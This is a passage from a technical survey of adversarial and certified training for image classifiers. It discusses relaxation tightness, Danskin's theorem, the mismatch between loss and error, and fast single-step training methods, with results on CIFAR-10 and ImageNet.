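The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Certified training raises certified accuracy but somewhat lowers ordinary accuracy, because the bound includes combinations of unit outputs that can never occur, and the network is trained to withstand those too.

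### Why looser bounds have trained better networks

In practice, training with a tighter relaxation has often made this drawback worse and given worse certified networks, the opposite of what one would expect. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same networks with each of five relaxations and certified each result with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives certified accuracy for convolutional networks, at a radius of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The tightness score measures how much each relaxation could certify on an undefended network, and higher means tighter.

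| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss? | Sensitive to weights? | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | no | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | no | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | yes | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | yes | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | yes | 70.2% | out of memory |

IBP, which gives the loosest bounds, came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and network tested. The exception was a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, where CROWN-IBP (R) was ahead by 0.7 percentage points.

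Jovanović and colleagues also proved that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could not do worse than a looser one. The tighter relaxation can certify any weights that the looser one can, so its best achievable result is at least as good. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but still did worse, so gradient descent must have found worse weights with it. The researchers attribute this to two properties of the loss.

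The first is continuity. CROWN bounds each ReLU from below with one of two lines, whichever fits better, and a tiny change in a weight can change which line it uses. In the paper's minimal example, the output is 1 + ReLU(x + w), where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a weight. CROWN's lower bound on the output is 1 when w is slightly below zero, but drops to almost 0 when w is slightly above. The gradient on either side of this jump does not reflect it.

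The second is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a straight line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear, while the DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree grows with the network's width and depth. For two hidden layers of 100 units, the paper's formula gives an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

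The explanation fits the table, since every relaxation except IBP has at least one of the two flaws, but a pattern across five relaxations is fairly weak evidence for a cause. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the flaws one at a time, but removing one usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. Later, *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tested the explanation more directly by changing the optimisation and keeping the relaxation. It smooths out the jumps and bumps in the loss, which, as its title indicates, makes tight relaxations usable for training. This result makes it more likely that the optimisation was the problem.

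### Between the two bounds

The best recent methods mix the lower and upper bounds. De Palma describes a family of losses with a setting α between 0 and 1, where 0 is pure adversarial training and 1 is pure training on the upper bound. In the two-unit example, taking a weighted average of the bounds directly gives 1 + 1.5α, which equals the true maximum when α is one third. For a real network, nobody knows the right value in advance. A mixed loss may also fall below the true maximum, so it guarantees nothing by itself, and proving robustness requires running branch and bound on the trained network.

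De Palma's own method adds a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The mixed loss keeps the student easy to verify, and a second term keeps its internal features close to the teacher's. The method improved the balance between ordinary and certified accuracy, and the student had much higher certified accuracy than its teacher. But De Palma writes that the best certifiable networks still balance accuracy and robustness less well than adversarially trained ones.

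Older CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 show the rough size of the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Jovanović and colleagues reached 29.0% certified accuracy with IBP training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained an 18-layer residual network with PGD-10, and it kept 50.5% accuracy under a 50-step attack with ten restarts. The best adversarially trained model now has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

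Certified accuracy is a lower limit on a network's true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit. Some of the gap between these figures may therefore be robustness that adversarially trained networks have but nobody can prove, and some may be adversarial examples that the attacks have missed. Narrowing this down requires both figures for the same network. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) reports both for each of its networks, using accuracy under attack as the most that an exact verifier could certify. The range between the two limits can be wide. On the CIFAR-100 questions from 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of the 200 images robust, found adversarial examples for 29 and left 71 undecided, so the true share of robust images is between 50% and 85.5%.

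## Whether an approximate maximum gives the right weight update

Adversarial training computes each weight update at the perturbation that the attack found, treating that perturbation as a constant. It is not obvious that this lowers the robust loss, because changing the weights changes the loss at the current perturbation and can also change which perturbation is the worst. The update ignores the second effect.

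### Danskin's theorem

A 1966 theorem by the mathematician John Danskin gives three conditions under which this is correct. Let g(θ, δ) be the loss on one example with weights θ and perturbation δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest value of g over the perturbation set S.

1. S is non-empty and compact, which for images means closed and bounded.
2. For every δ in S, g is differentiable in θ.
3. The weight gradient ∇g(θ, δ) varies continuously with θ and δ together.

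Then φ has a slope in every direction h:

φ′(θ; h) = max over δ in S*(θ) of h · ∇g(θ, δ)

Here S*(θ) is the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one, δ*, then φ is differentiable and its gradient is ∇g(θ, δ*), which is what adversarial training computes. Only the current maximisers affect the slope, because a perturbation with a clearly lower loss stays below the maximum after a small enough change in the weights. If there are several maximisers, the slope of φ in any direction is that of the maximiser whose loss rises fastest in that direction.

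We can check this on the linear classifier with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.3. The worst perturbation moves x to (0.7, 1.3), where the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the weights is −0.475 · (0.7, 1.3). Differentiating the exact formula for the robust loss gives the same vector.

Mądry and colleagues used the theorem to justify their training method. They acknowledged that two of its assumptions fail for neural networks, because ReLU units make the loss non-smooth and PGD finds only local maxima. But the adversarial training loss fell steadily in their experiments, and they concluded that the method works reliably.

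### Several worst perturbations

They also went further than the theorem, concluding in a corollary that if δ is any maximiser with a nonzero weight gradient, a small step against that gradient lowers φ. The proof takes h to be the gradient and shows that φ rises in that direction. But a function that rises in one direction need not fall in the opposite one. Cevher (2023) gives a simple counterexample in the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. The highest value of xδ for δ between −1 and 1 is |x|, which rises in both directions from zero.

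At x = 0 there is nothing left to gain, so a second weight makes the problem clearer. Let

φ(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θ₁ + 2δθ₂ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂|.

At θ = (0, 0), every δ gives the same loss, so every δ is a maximiser. The weight gradient at δ = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of −0.1 · (1, 2) leads to θ = (−0.1, −0.2). This step lowers the loss at δ = 1 from 0 to −0.5 but raises the loss at δ = −1 from 0 to 0.3, so φ, the maximum over δ, rises to 0.3. Any smaller step in that direction also raises φ, by three times the step size. The gradient at δ = 0 is (1, 0), and a step of −0.1 · (1, 0) lowers φ to −0.1.

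Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, published the error along with a remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to text, describes the calculation:

1. Find several adversarial examples for each input.
2. Compute a weight gradient for each.
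3. Find the weighted average of these gradients that has the smallest length.
4. Move the weights against that average.

In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their shortest weighted average is (1, 0), the direction that lowers φ. An update with M adversarial examples per input takes roughly M times as much computation as an update with one.

Latorre and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, their method trained more stably than PGD and gained robustness faster early in training, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales each unit's output using its average and spread over the minibatch). They found that PGD still did better for the usual networks, with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and write that current theory cannot explain why.

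### Do ties matter in practice?

Exact ties should be rare. In the example they require θ₂ to be exactly zero, which a random choice of weights would almost never give. But training takes steps of finite size, so a near-tie can cause the same problem. At θ = (0, 0.01), δ = 1 is the only maximiser and its gradient points uphill, as the theorem requires. A step of −0.1 times that gradient still raises φ from 0.02 to 0.28, because it overshoots the point where δ = −1 becomes the maximiser. Only step sizes below about 0.013 lower φ.

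Near-ties appear to be common in trained networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at many separate peaks with very similar losses, in directions from the image that were roughly at right angles to each other. Cevher reports the same pattern in the seminar slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. But similar losses at distant perturbations don't prove that the weight gradients conflict. If the gradients point in roughly the same direction, training can use any of the peaks.

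Even conflicting gradients may do less harm than the example suggests. The function φ = θ₁ + 2|θ₂| is convex, and a step on a convex function can raise the loss while bringing the weights closer to a better solution. Here, the bad step from the origin to (−0.1, −0.2) reduces the distance to the point (−1, 0), where φ = −1, from 1 to 0.92. If a convex function has a minimum, such steps converge to it when the step sizes shrink suitably over time. This guarantee doesn't carry over to neural networks, whose losses are not convex, but standard training also takes many steps that raise the total loss, because each step uses only a minibatch. Cevher acknowledges in the lecture that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

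### Kinks in the loss

The highest loss can lie exactly on a kink, a point where the loss isn't differentiable, so an adversary looking for it may end up there. Mądry and colleagues argued that ReLU units cause no trouble because such points make up a vanishingly small part of the space, but this would be convincing only if the adversary chose inputs at random.

In the toy network with margin 0.2 + |x − b|, the weight b is 0.1 and x can range from −0.3 to 0.3. The worst input is x = b, where the two ReLU units switch. If b changes a little, the worst input moves with it and the robust loss stays at 0.598, so the true gradient with respect to b is zero. If the attack stops at x = 0.11, the loss is within 0.005 of its maximum, but the gradient is 0.448. If it stops at 0.09, the gradient is −0.448. The error does no harm in this network because b has no effect on the robust loss. In a larger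 network, b would also affect the loss on other examples, and the error would add noise to the update.

### Attacks that stop short

Mądry and colleagues offered a separate argument for attacks that end at a local maximum. If we shrink the perturbation set to a region in which the local maximum is the highest point, the theorem applies to that region, and training makes progress against an adversary confined to it. This is true for the smaller region, but the robust loss depends on the whole set, and a step that lowers the loss at one local maximum can raise it at another.

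*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that Danskin's theorem does not strictly apply when the inner problem is solved inexactly, and relies on good results in practice. Liang and colleagues warn that a substantially suboptimal perturbation can give a misleading weight gradient, and that most training runs stop the attack early. The gradient can be misleading even when the loss is close to its maximum. At θ = (0, 0.01) in the earlier example, the loss at δ = −1 is only 0.04 below the maximum, but its gradient is (1, −2) instead of (1, 2), and a step against that gradient raises φ.

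A small gap in the loss does guarantee a small error in the gradient if g is strongly concave in δ. This means that g curves downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as −(μ/2)‖δ‖² for some μ > 0. On a convex perturbation set there is then exactly one maximiser, δ*. Suppose the attack finds a perturbation δ̂ whose loss is within γ of the maximum. Strong concavity gives

(μ/2)‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ γ, so ‖δ̂ − δ*‖ ≤ √(2γ/μ).

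If moving the perturbation by a distance d changes the weight gradient by at most Cd, then

‖∇g(θ, δ̂) − ∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ C√(2γ/μ).

To halve this bound, the attack has to cut its gap to the maximum to a quarter. The step still points downhill as long as the error is smaller than the true gradient. A rough attack is therefore enough while the gradient is large, usually early in training, but near a solution the error can be as large as the gradient, and progress may stall.

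Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale*, assume strong concavity to prove that adversarial training with an inexact attack approaches a point of zero gradient at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of updates. This is the standard rate for ordinary training, so under the assumption the inner problem adds computation to each update but doesn't change how the bound improves with more updates. They write that the assumption keeps the analysis tractable, and cite Sinha and colleagues (2018) to justify it.

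In that setting, the adversary has no fixed radius. Instead it pays a penalty for distance, and maximises

loss(δ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖².

If the loss never curves upwards more sharply than (H/2)‖δ‖², then any λ above H makes the penalised objective strongly concave, with μ = λ − H. For example, the loss δ + 1.5δ² has H = 3. With λ = 5, the objective becomes δ − δ², which has μ = 2 and peaks at δ = 0.5. An attack that stops at 0.4 is 0.01 below the maximum value. By the bound, it is at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1 from the peak, which is also the actual distance.

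The method requires smooth activation functions, because a ReLU network has kinks, where no finite H exists. It also requires a large λ when the loss is strongly curved. At the maximum, δ equals the gradient of the loss divided by λ, so a large λ keeps the perturbations small. The result therefore covers robustness to fairly small perturbations and doesn't apply to ordinary adversarial training at a radius of 8/255.

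### The loss is not the error

Even an exact maximiser of the loss may be the wrong perturbation to train on. Networks with several classes usually train on cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose there are three classes, the first is correct, and the adversary can make the network produce either of two outputs.

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
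|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.916 | correct |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.799 | wrong |

An adversary that maximises cross-entropy chooses the first output and misses the misclassification. The weight update then raises the network's confidence on an input it already classifies correctly.

Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, trace the shortcomings of adversarial training to this mismatch between loss and error. Cross-entropy suits the learner because it gives an upper bound on the error. When a prediction is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. If the loss stays below that under every allowed perturbation, none of them causes an error. The bound is of little use to the adversary, because raising an upper bound on the error need not raise the error itself. With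 ten classes, a prediction can be correct at any loss up to ln 10, or 2.303, so a prediction with a loss between 0.693 and 2.303 may be right or wrong. With two classes the problem disappears, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

Robey and colleagues therefore have the adversary maximise the score of a wrong label minus the score of the correct one, over all perturbations and all wrong labels. The network misclassifies an input when this difference is positive, so an adversary that solves its problem exactly finds an error whenever one exists. In the example, the differences in log-probability are −0.29 and 0.20, so the adversary chooses the second output. The learner still minimises cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation, so the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity and the game is not zero-sum.

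Their algorithm, BETA (best targeted attack), attacks each image once for every wrong label and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image. By the finer count, an update with ten-step attacks takes 9 × 10 × 2 + 3 = 183 units, about eight times the 23 for PGD-10.

Cevher's lecture gives CIFAR-10 results for BETA, PGD-10, TRADES and MART, another variant of adversarial training. Each network was tested with five attacks, both at its best point during training and at the end. The table gives the lowest of the five figures in each case.

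| Training method | Unaltered images, best point | Lowest under attack, best point | Lowest under attack, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 44.8% | 41.1% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.0% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

At the best point in training, ten-step BETA is only 0.7 percentage points more robust than PGD-10, though it is 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. By the end of training, the lead in robustness grows to 4.7 points because BETA shows almost no robust overfitting. Stopping PGD training at the right time therefore gives most of the benefit without the extra computation. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the new objective and how much from running nine attacks instead of one.

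BETA also lacks the justification that Danskin's theorem gives for treating the perturbation as a constant during training. The theorem applies when the perturbation maximises the same loss that the weights minimise. In BETA the perturbation maximises a different objective, so a change in it can affect the training loss to first order.

Cross-entropy can also make a gradient attack fail when a network's scores are far apart. If the score for the correct label is 120 higher than for any other, the gradient of the loss is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, leaving the attack no direction to follow. Dividing all scores by 100 restores the gradient without changing any prediction. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* found that adversarial training of text classifiers can accidentally produce badly miscalibrated networks that looked up to three times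 as robust as they were until the researchers rescaled the scores.

### The loss surface over the weights

The inner maximisation also changes the shape of the function that the outer minimisation descends. In standard training with a smooth loss, nearby weights have similar gradients, but in adversarial training a tiny change in the weights can move the worst perturbation from one side of the set to the other, which makes the gradient jump. In the example, the gradient switches from (1, 2) to (1, −2) as θ₂ passes through zero. If moving between two perturbations changes the weight gradient by at most C times the distance between them, the jump is at most 2εC, because two points in a set of radius ε are at most 2ε apart.

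*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a large radius scatters the gradients in this way and slows convergence. When the minimum is at a kink, the gradient stays large right up to it, so with a fixed learning rate the weights keep jumping across the minimum. Lowering the learning rate shortens the jumps. This may be one reason the adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate, although standard training often shows the same pattern. The 2020 paper proposed raising and lowering the learning rate periodically, which clearly improved robustness.

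A large radius can also leave training stuck on a plateau near its starting point. A linear classifier shows why. Let cⱼ be the average of yxⱼ over the training set, which measures how well input j predicts the label by itself. With all weights at zero, the loss is ln 2 on every example. If weight j then moves in the helpful direction, the robust loss changes at the rate

½(ε − |cⱼ|).

Suppose the most useful input has |cⱼ| = 0.25. In standard training, where ε = 0, the loss falls at a rate of 0.125. At ε = 0.2 the rate is only 0.025, a fifth as steep. At ε = 0.3 the loss rises in every direction. Because the robust loss of a linear classifier is convex, zero weights are then optimal, and the classifier gives every input the same score. Neural networks can fail in a similar way. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD ended up predicting one fixed class, even though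 standard training of the same networks worked. Starting with a small radius and increasing it gradually would make the initial slope steeper, but it can't help a linear classifier if zero is the best solution at the final radius.

The weights may also fail to settle. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of the game in which the two sides take turns making their best reply to each other. It proves that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier on simple data, although the game has a unique, robust equilibrium.

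Such a cycle can arise when an input predicts the label only weakly. Suppose the input's average is 0.1y and the radius is 0.3. If its weight is positive, the adversary shifts the average to −0.2y. The best weight is then negative, so the adversary shifts the average to 0.4y, and the best weight becomes positive again. The robust choice is a weight of zero. Practical training changes the weights only slightly between attacks, so in this example the weight would hover around zero, at a distance set by the learning rate.

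Minibatch size also matters for large networks. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues spread the adversarial training of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet over more machines and enlarged the minibatches to match, accuracy fell sharply on both altered and unaltered images. Larger minibatches mean fewer updates per epoch, which causes the same problem in standard training. A known remedy there, a separate learning rate for each layer, worked here too. They also rounded the weight gradients to 8 bits before sending them between machines, which lowered robust accuracy by only 0.55 percentage points. So training seems to work despite some error in the weight gradient, at least when the errors are random and average out over many updates. But a weak attack may miss the same kind of perturbation every time, and those errors don't average out.

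## The case that a coarse maximum is enough

Researchers have nevertheless trained robust networks with attacks that fall well short of the true maximum. The argument that such attacks are good enough has four premises:

1. The local maxima of the loss around an image have similar values, so it matters little which one the attack finds.
2. Early in training, weak attacks are enough.
3. The weights change little from one update to the next, so perturbations computed for older weights still work.
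4. The finished model has to be robust, but the attack used to train it need not be optimal.

### Local maxima with similar losses

The main evidence that the maxima are similar comes from the 100,000 restarts that Mądry and colleagues ran around a handful of images. The loss levelled off after a few steps in each run, and none ended with an unusually high value. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist. They also saw no point in restarting the attack several times on the same minibatch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it appears.

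However, two perturbations with nearly the same loss can lie on opposite sides of the decision boundary, so restarts can still uncover new errors. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under a single run of 40 steps, 90.4% under 20 such runs, and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy stayed at about 57% when the attack grew to 100 steps, but fell to 52.9% with 1,000 restarts. (The standard error of the last figure is about 1.6 points, because it comes from 1,000 test images.) Restarts seem to uncover fewer new errors at small radii. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that using ten restarts instead of one on ImageNet, at a radius of 2/255, lowered a network's accuracy only from 43.46% to 43.43%.

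Missing these errors is a serious fault in a test but matters less in training, because an image just on the correct side of the boundary still has a fairly high loss and affects the weight update.

### Weak attacks early in training

To study how good the attack has to be at each stage, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, defined a measure called FOSC (first-order stationary condition). It is the amount by which the loss would still rise if the gradient g were the same everywhere in the perturbation set and the attack moved to the best point. For an L∞ radius ε and a perturbation δ,

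FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g

For example, let ε = 0.1, g = (3, −1) and δ = (0.1, 0.05). Then FOSC is 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15. All of this comes from the second pixel, whose perturbation should be −0.1.

FOSC is zero at a local maximum, but it can also be zero elsewhere. In the two-unit network from earlier, the gradient is zero at δ = −0.2, so FOSC is zero there too, even though the loss is at its lowest.

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs with PGD-10. When they used FGSM instead for the first 20 epochs, the final network was significantly more robust, and PGD came closer to local maxima late in training. They suggest that very hard examples at the start may hinder the learning of useful features.

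By contrast, they found that late in training the most robust networks were those whose final attacks had the lowest FOSC, even when the losses at those perturbations were almost the same. But with a step size of ε/6, going from 10 steps to 40 made little or no difference, since 12 such steps are enough to cross the whole perturbation set.

Their own method stops attacking an image once its FOSC falls below a threshold that shrinks to zero by epoch 100. A Wide ResNet trained this way had 48.70% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Under C&W, an attack that uses a different loss, the gain was only half a percentage point. The method doesn't save time either. In *Amata*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2020) measured 26,127 seconds for it and 23,108 for PGD-10.

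Amata is a simpler schedule that does save time. In epoch t of T, it works as follows.

1. Set the number of attack steps to K = K_min + (K_max − K_min) · t/T.
2. Set the step size to τ/K, so that the steps can cover the same total distance τ whatever their number.
3. Run PGD with these settings on each minibatch and update the weights.

For CIFAR-10, Ye and colleagues increased K from 2 to 10 with τ = 20/255, so the attack began with two steps of 10/255 and ended with about ten steps of 2/255. It averaged about six steps, so each update needed about seven passes instead of the eleven for PGD-10. Training should therefore take 64% as long as with PGD-10, and the measured figure was 62%. The resulting network had 47.62% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.31% for PGD-10 training.

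Training with a two-step attack throughout gave only 31.70%. Ye and colleagues found that the loss becomes steeper around each image during training, and that by epoch 10 a two-step attack no longer produced strong adversarial examples. The evidence therefore supports using weak attacks at the start of training, but not throughout.

### Reusing earlier computation

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, removed the separate attack passes altogether. Instead, a single pass serves both the attack and the weight update. Their method replays each minibatch m times:

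1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images and run one forward and backward pass.
2. Use the weight gradient to update the weights.
3. Use the input gradient to move δ by ε · sign(g), and clip it to the radius.
4. After m replays, go on to the next minibatch, keeping δ as the starting point.

The perturbation is always one update behind, because step 3 uses a gradient computed before the weights changed. Shafahi and colleagues also divide the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in standard training. On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, training took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for standard training and 5,418 for PGD-7 training. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 46.82%, one point higher than after PGD-7 training, and accuracy on unaltered images was 1.3 points lower. With m = 2, robust accuracy was only 33.92%.

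The method did less well on ImageNet. At a radius of 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with four replays had 31.8% accuracy under PGD-100, while two-step PGD training gave 36.3% but took 3.5 times as long. A larger network can make up most of the difference. ResNet-152 reached 36.0% with replays and, based on Shafahi and colleagues' estimate of its relative training time, would finish about 30% sooner than the two-step run. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still used the method to train all its robust models.

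δ carries over to the next minibatch, which contains different images, and Wong and colleagues saw little reason to expect a perturbation made for one image to suit another. When they tested this in single-step training, starting from the previous minibatch's perturbation gave 42.37% robust accuracy, while a random start gave 44.01%. The benefit therefore seems to come from using a nonzero start, and these results give little evidence about whether old perturbations stay useful.

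Better evidence comes from methods that reuse a perturbation on the same image. AttackRider, described earlier, trains on perturbations up to five updates old with almost no change in accuracy under AutoAttack. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), reuses much older perturbations. According to *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025), it starts each attack from the perturbation of the previous epoch. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) points out that this takes more memory, because the program has to store a perturbation for every training image. Stored as 32-bit numbers, these perturbations take about 0.6 gigabytes for CIFAR-10 and 4.9 gigabytes for the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet.

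YOPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in *You Only Propagate Once*, reuses part of the gradient instead. The perturbation enters the network only through the first layer, so by the chain rule the input gradient is the first layer's derivative multiplied by p, the gradient of the loss at the first layer's output. YOPO reuses p because computing it takes a full pass, while computing the first layer's derivative takes very little work.

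1. Run one full forward and backward pass and keep p.
2. Take n attack steps with p held fixed, rerunning only the first layer.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 m times, adding up the weight gradients, and then update the weights once.

YOPO-5-3 thus takes 15 attack steps with only five full passes. On CIFAR-10, a Wide ResNet-34 trained this way had 47.98% accuracy under PGD-20 after 476 minutes, compared with 47.04% after 2,713 minutes of PGD-10 training. But much of the saving came from running fewer epochs, as Zhang and colleagues used 40 for YOPO and 105 for PGD. Each epoch took about 12 minutes with YOPO and about 26 with PGD-10, so the method itself was a little over twice as fast.

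If the first layer is a plain convolution, it is linear and its derivative is constant. Since p is also fixed, all n steps go in the same direction, and three steps of 2/255 equal one step of 6/255. YOPO-5-3 is then a five-step attack with long steps, and its success suggests that a few long steps can replace many short ones.

This would fit the results for shorter PGD attacks. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues got 96.56% robust accuracy from PGD-40 training but only 77.00% from PGD-10. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Ten steps of that size cover only a third of the radius, so an attack can fail where ten longer steps would have worked.

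### One step from a random start

Wong and colleagues went further and used a single step throughout training. Earlier attempts with FGSM had failed. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii the network fitted the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces and had no robustness to PGD. Wong and colleagues changed only the starting point and the step size:

1. Choose each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε.
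2. Add α · sign(g), with α = 1.25ε.
3. Clip δ to the radius and update the weights.

Wong and colleagues also used 16-bit arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls during training to speed up every method they compared. The table shows what each method needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training method | Epochs | Passes per update | Epochs × passes | Minutes |
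|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 | 10 | 8 | 80 | 17.5 |
| Replayed minibatches, m = 8 | 80 | 1 | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM, random start | 15 | 2 | 30 | 6.3 |

The pass count predicts these times almost exactly. Replaying minibatches takes the fewest passes per update, but it needs so many more epochs that it is no faster than PGD-7.

Wong and colleagues' random-start FGSM training reached 46.06% robust accuracy in 12 minutes, about the same as Mądry and colleagues' published 45.8%. PGD-7 training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes. Training with a coarse maximum therefore matched the accuracy published in 2017 but fell 4.6 percentage points short of an up-to-date baseline. These results support a weaker claim than Wong and colleagues' conclusion that single-step training is as effective as PGD training and that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training".

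A network trained with a single-step attack may look robust only because the test attack fails. Wong and colleagues ruled this out for small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which proved 96.8% of test images robust at a radius of 0.1 for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. They had trained both networks at a radius of 0.3, where exact verification took too long. Under a PGD attack at that larger radius, the FGSM-trained network was about one percentage point less accurate than the PGD-trained one.

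The method is also sensitive to the step size. Suppose the sign of a pixel's gradient doesn't depend on the starting point. With a step of 1.25ε, the pixel ends at the edge of its range 62.5% of the time, and on average it ends 0.86ε from its original value. With a step of 2ε it always ends at the edge, as it does in plain FGSM. The 2ε step and plain FGSM both gave 0.00% robust accuracy, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting, while the weaker attack with a 1.25ε step produced a much better network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion attribute this to its shorter perturbations, over which the loss is closer to linear and a single gradient describes it more accurately.

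If this explanation is right, single-step training should get worse as the radius grows, and it does. At a radius of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy for random-start FGSM and 30.65% for PGD-10.

### A controlled comparison

The methods are hard to rank from these results because the experiments used different networks, numbers of epochs and learning-rate schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, therefore rewrote more than twenty methods in one codebase. They trained a ResNet-18 with each method for 100 epochs, using the same optimiser and image augmentation and no extra data. They ran every method with three random seeds and kept the version of each network that did best under PGD-10 on held-out images.

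The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack, with training times in seconds, for a selection of the methods. CIFAR-100 has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. (YOPO and Amata were not included.)

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 19.77% | 28,573 |
| PGD, no averaging | 44.33% | 6,954 | 21.44% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
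| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| Replayed minibatches | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| FGSM, plain | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 14.87% | 8,109 |

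LIET, NuAT and N-FGSM are single-step methods with some protection against catastrophic overfitting. LIET removes information about the label during training, NuAT penalises outputs that vary too much around an image, and N-FGSM draws its random start from a range wider than the radius. Plain FGSM probably avoids 0% here because Pan and Yao kept the best version of each network, which came from before any collapse. Wong and colleagues got a similar 38.86% under PGD by stopping plain FGSM training early.

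Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or surpass multi-step training with much less computation. Whether they surpass it depends on whether the multi-step baseline, PGD, uses weight averaging. This technique takes a running average of the weights, here over roughly the last 2,000 updates, as the final model. On CIFAR-10, it added about 1% to PGD's training time and raised its robust accuracy by more than six percentage points. Of the 19 faster methods, 15 beat PGD without averaging on CIFAR-10, though minibatch replay did so by only 0.01 points. None beat PGD with averaging.

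The version with averaging is the fairer baseline because Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method. The 44.33% without it also looks low next to the 46.72% that Zhan and colleagues got from PGD-10 with a ResNet-18. LIET is half a point behind the averaged baseline on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 points behind on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet it is 0.1 points ahead, which is within the variation between seeds. "Match" is therefore a fair description, and LIET takes about 40% as long as the baseline.

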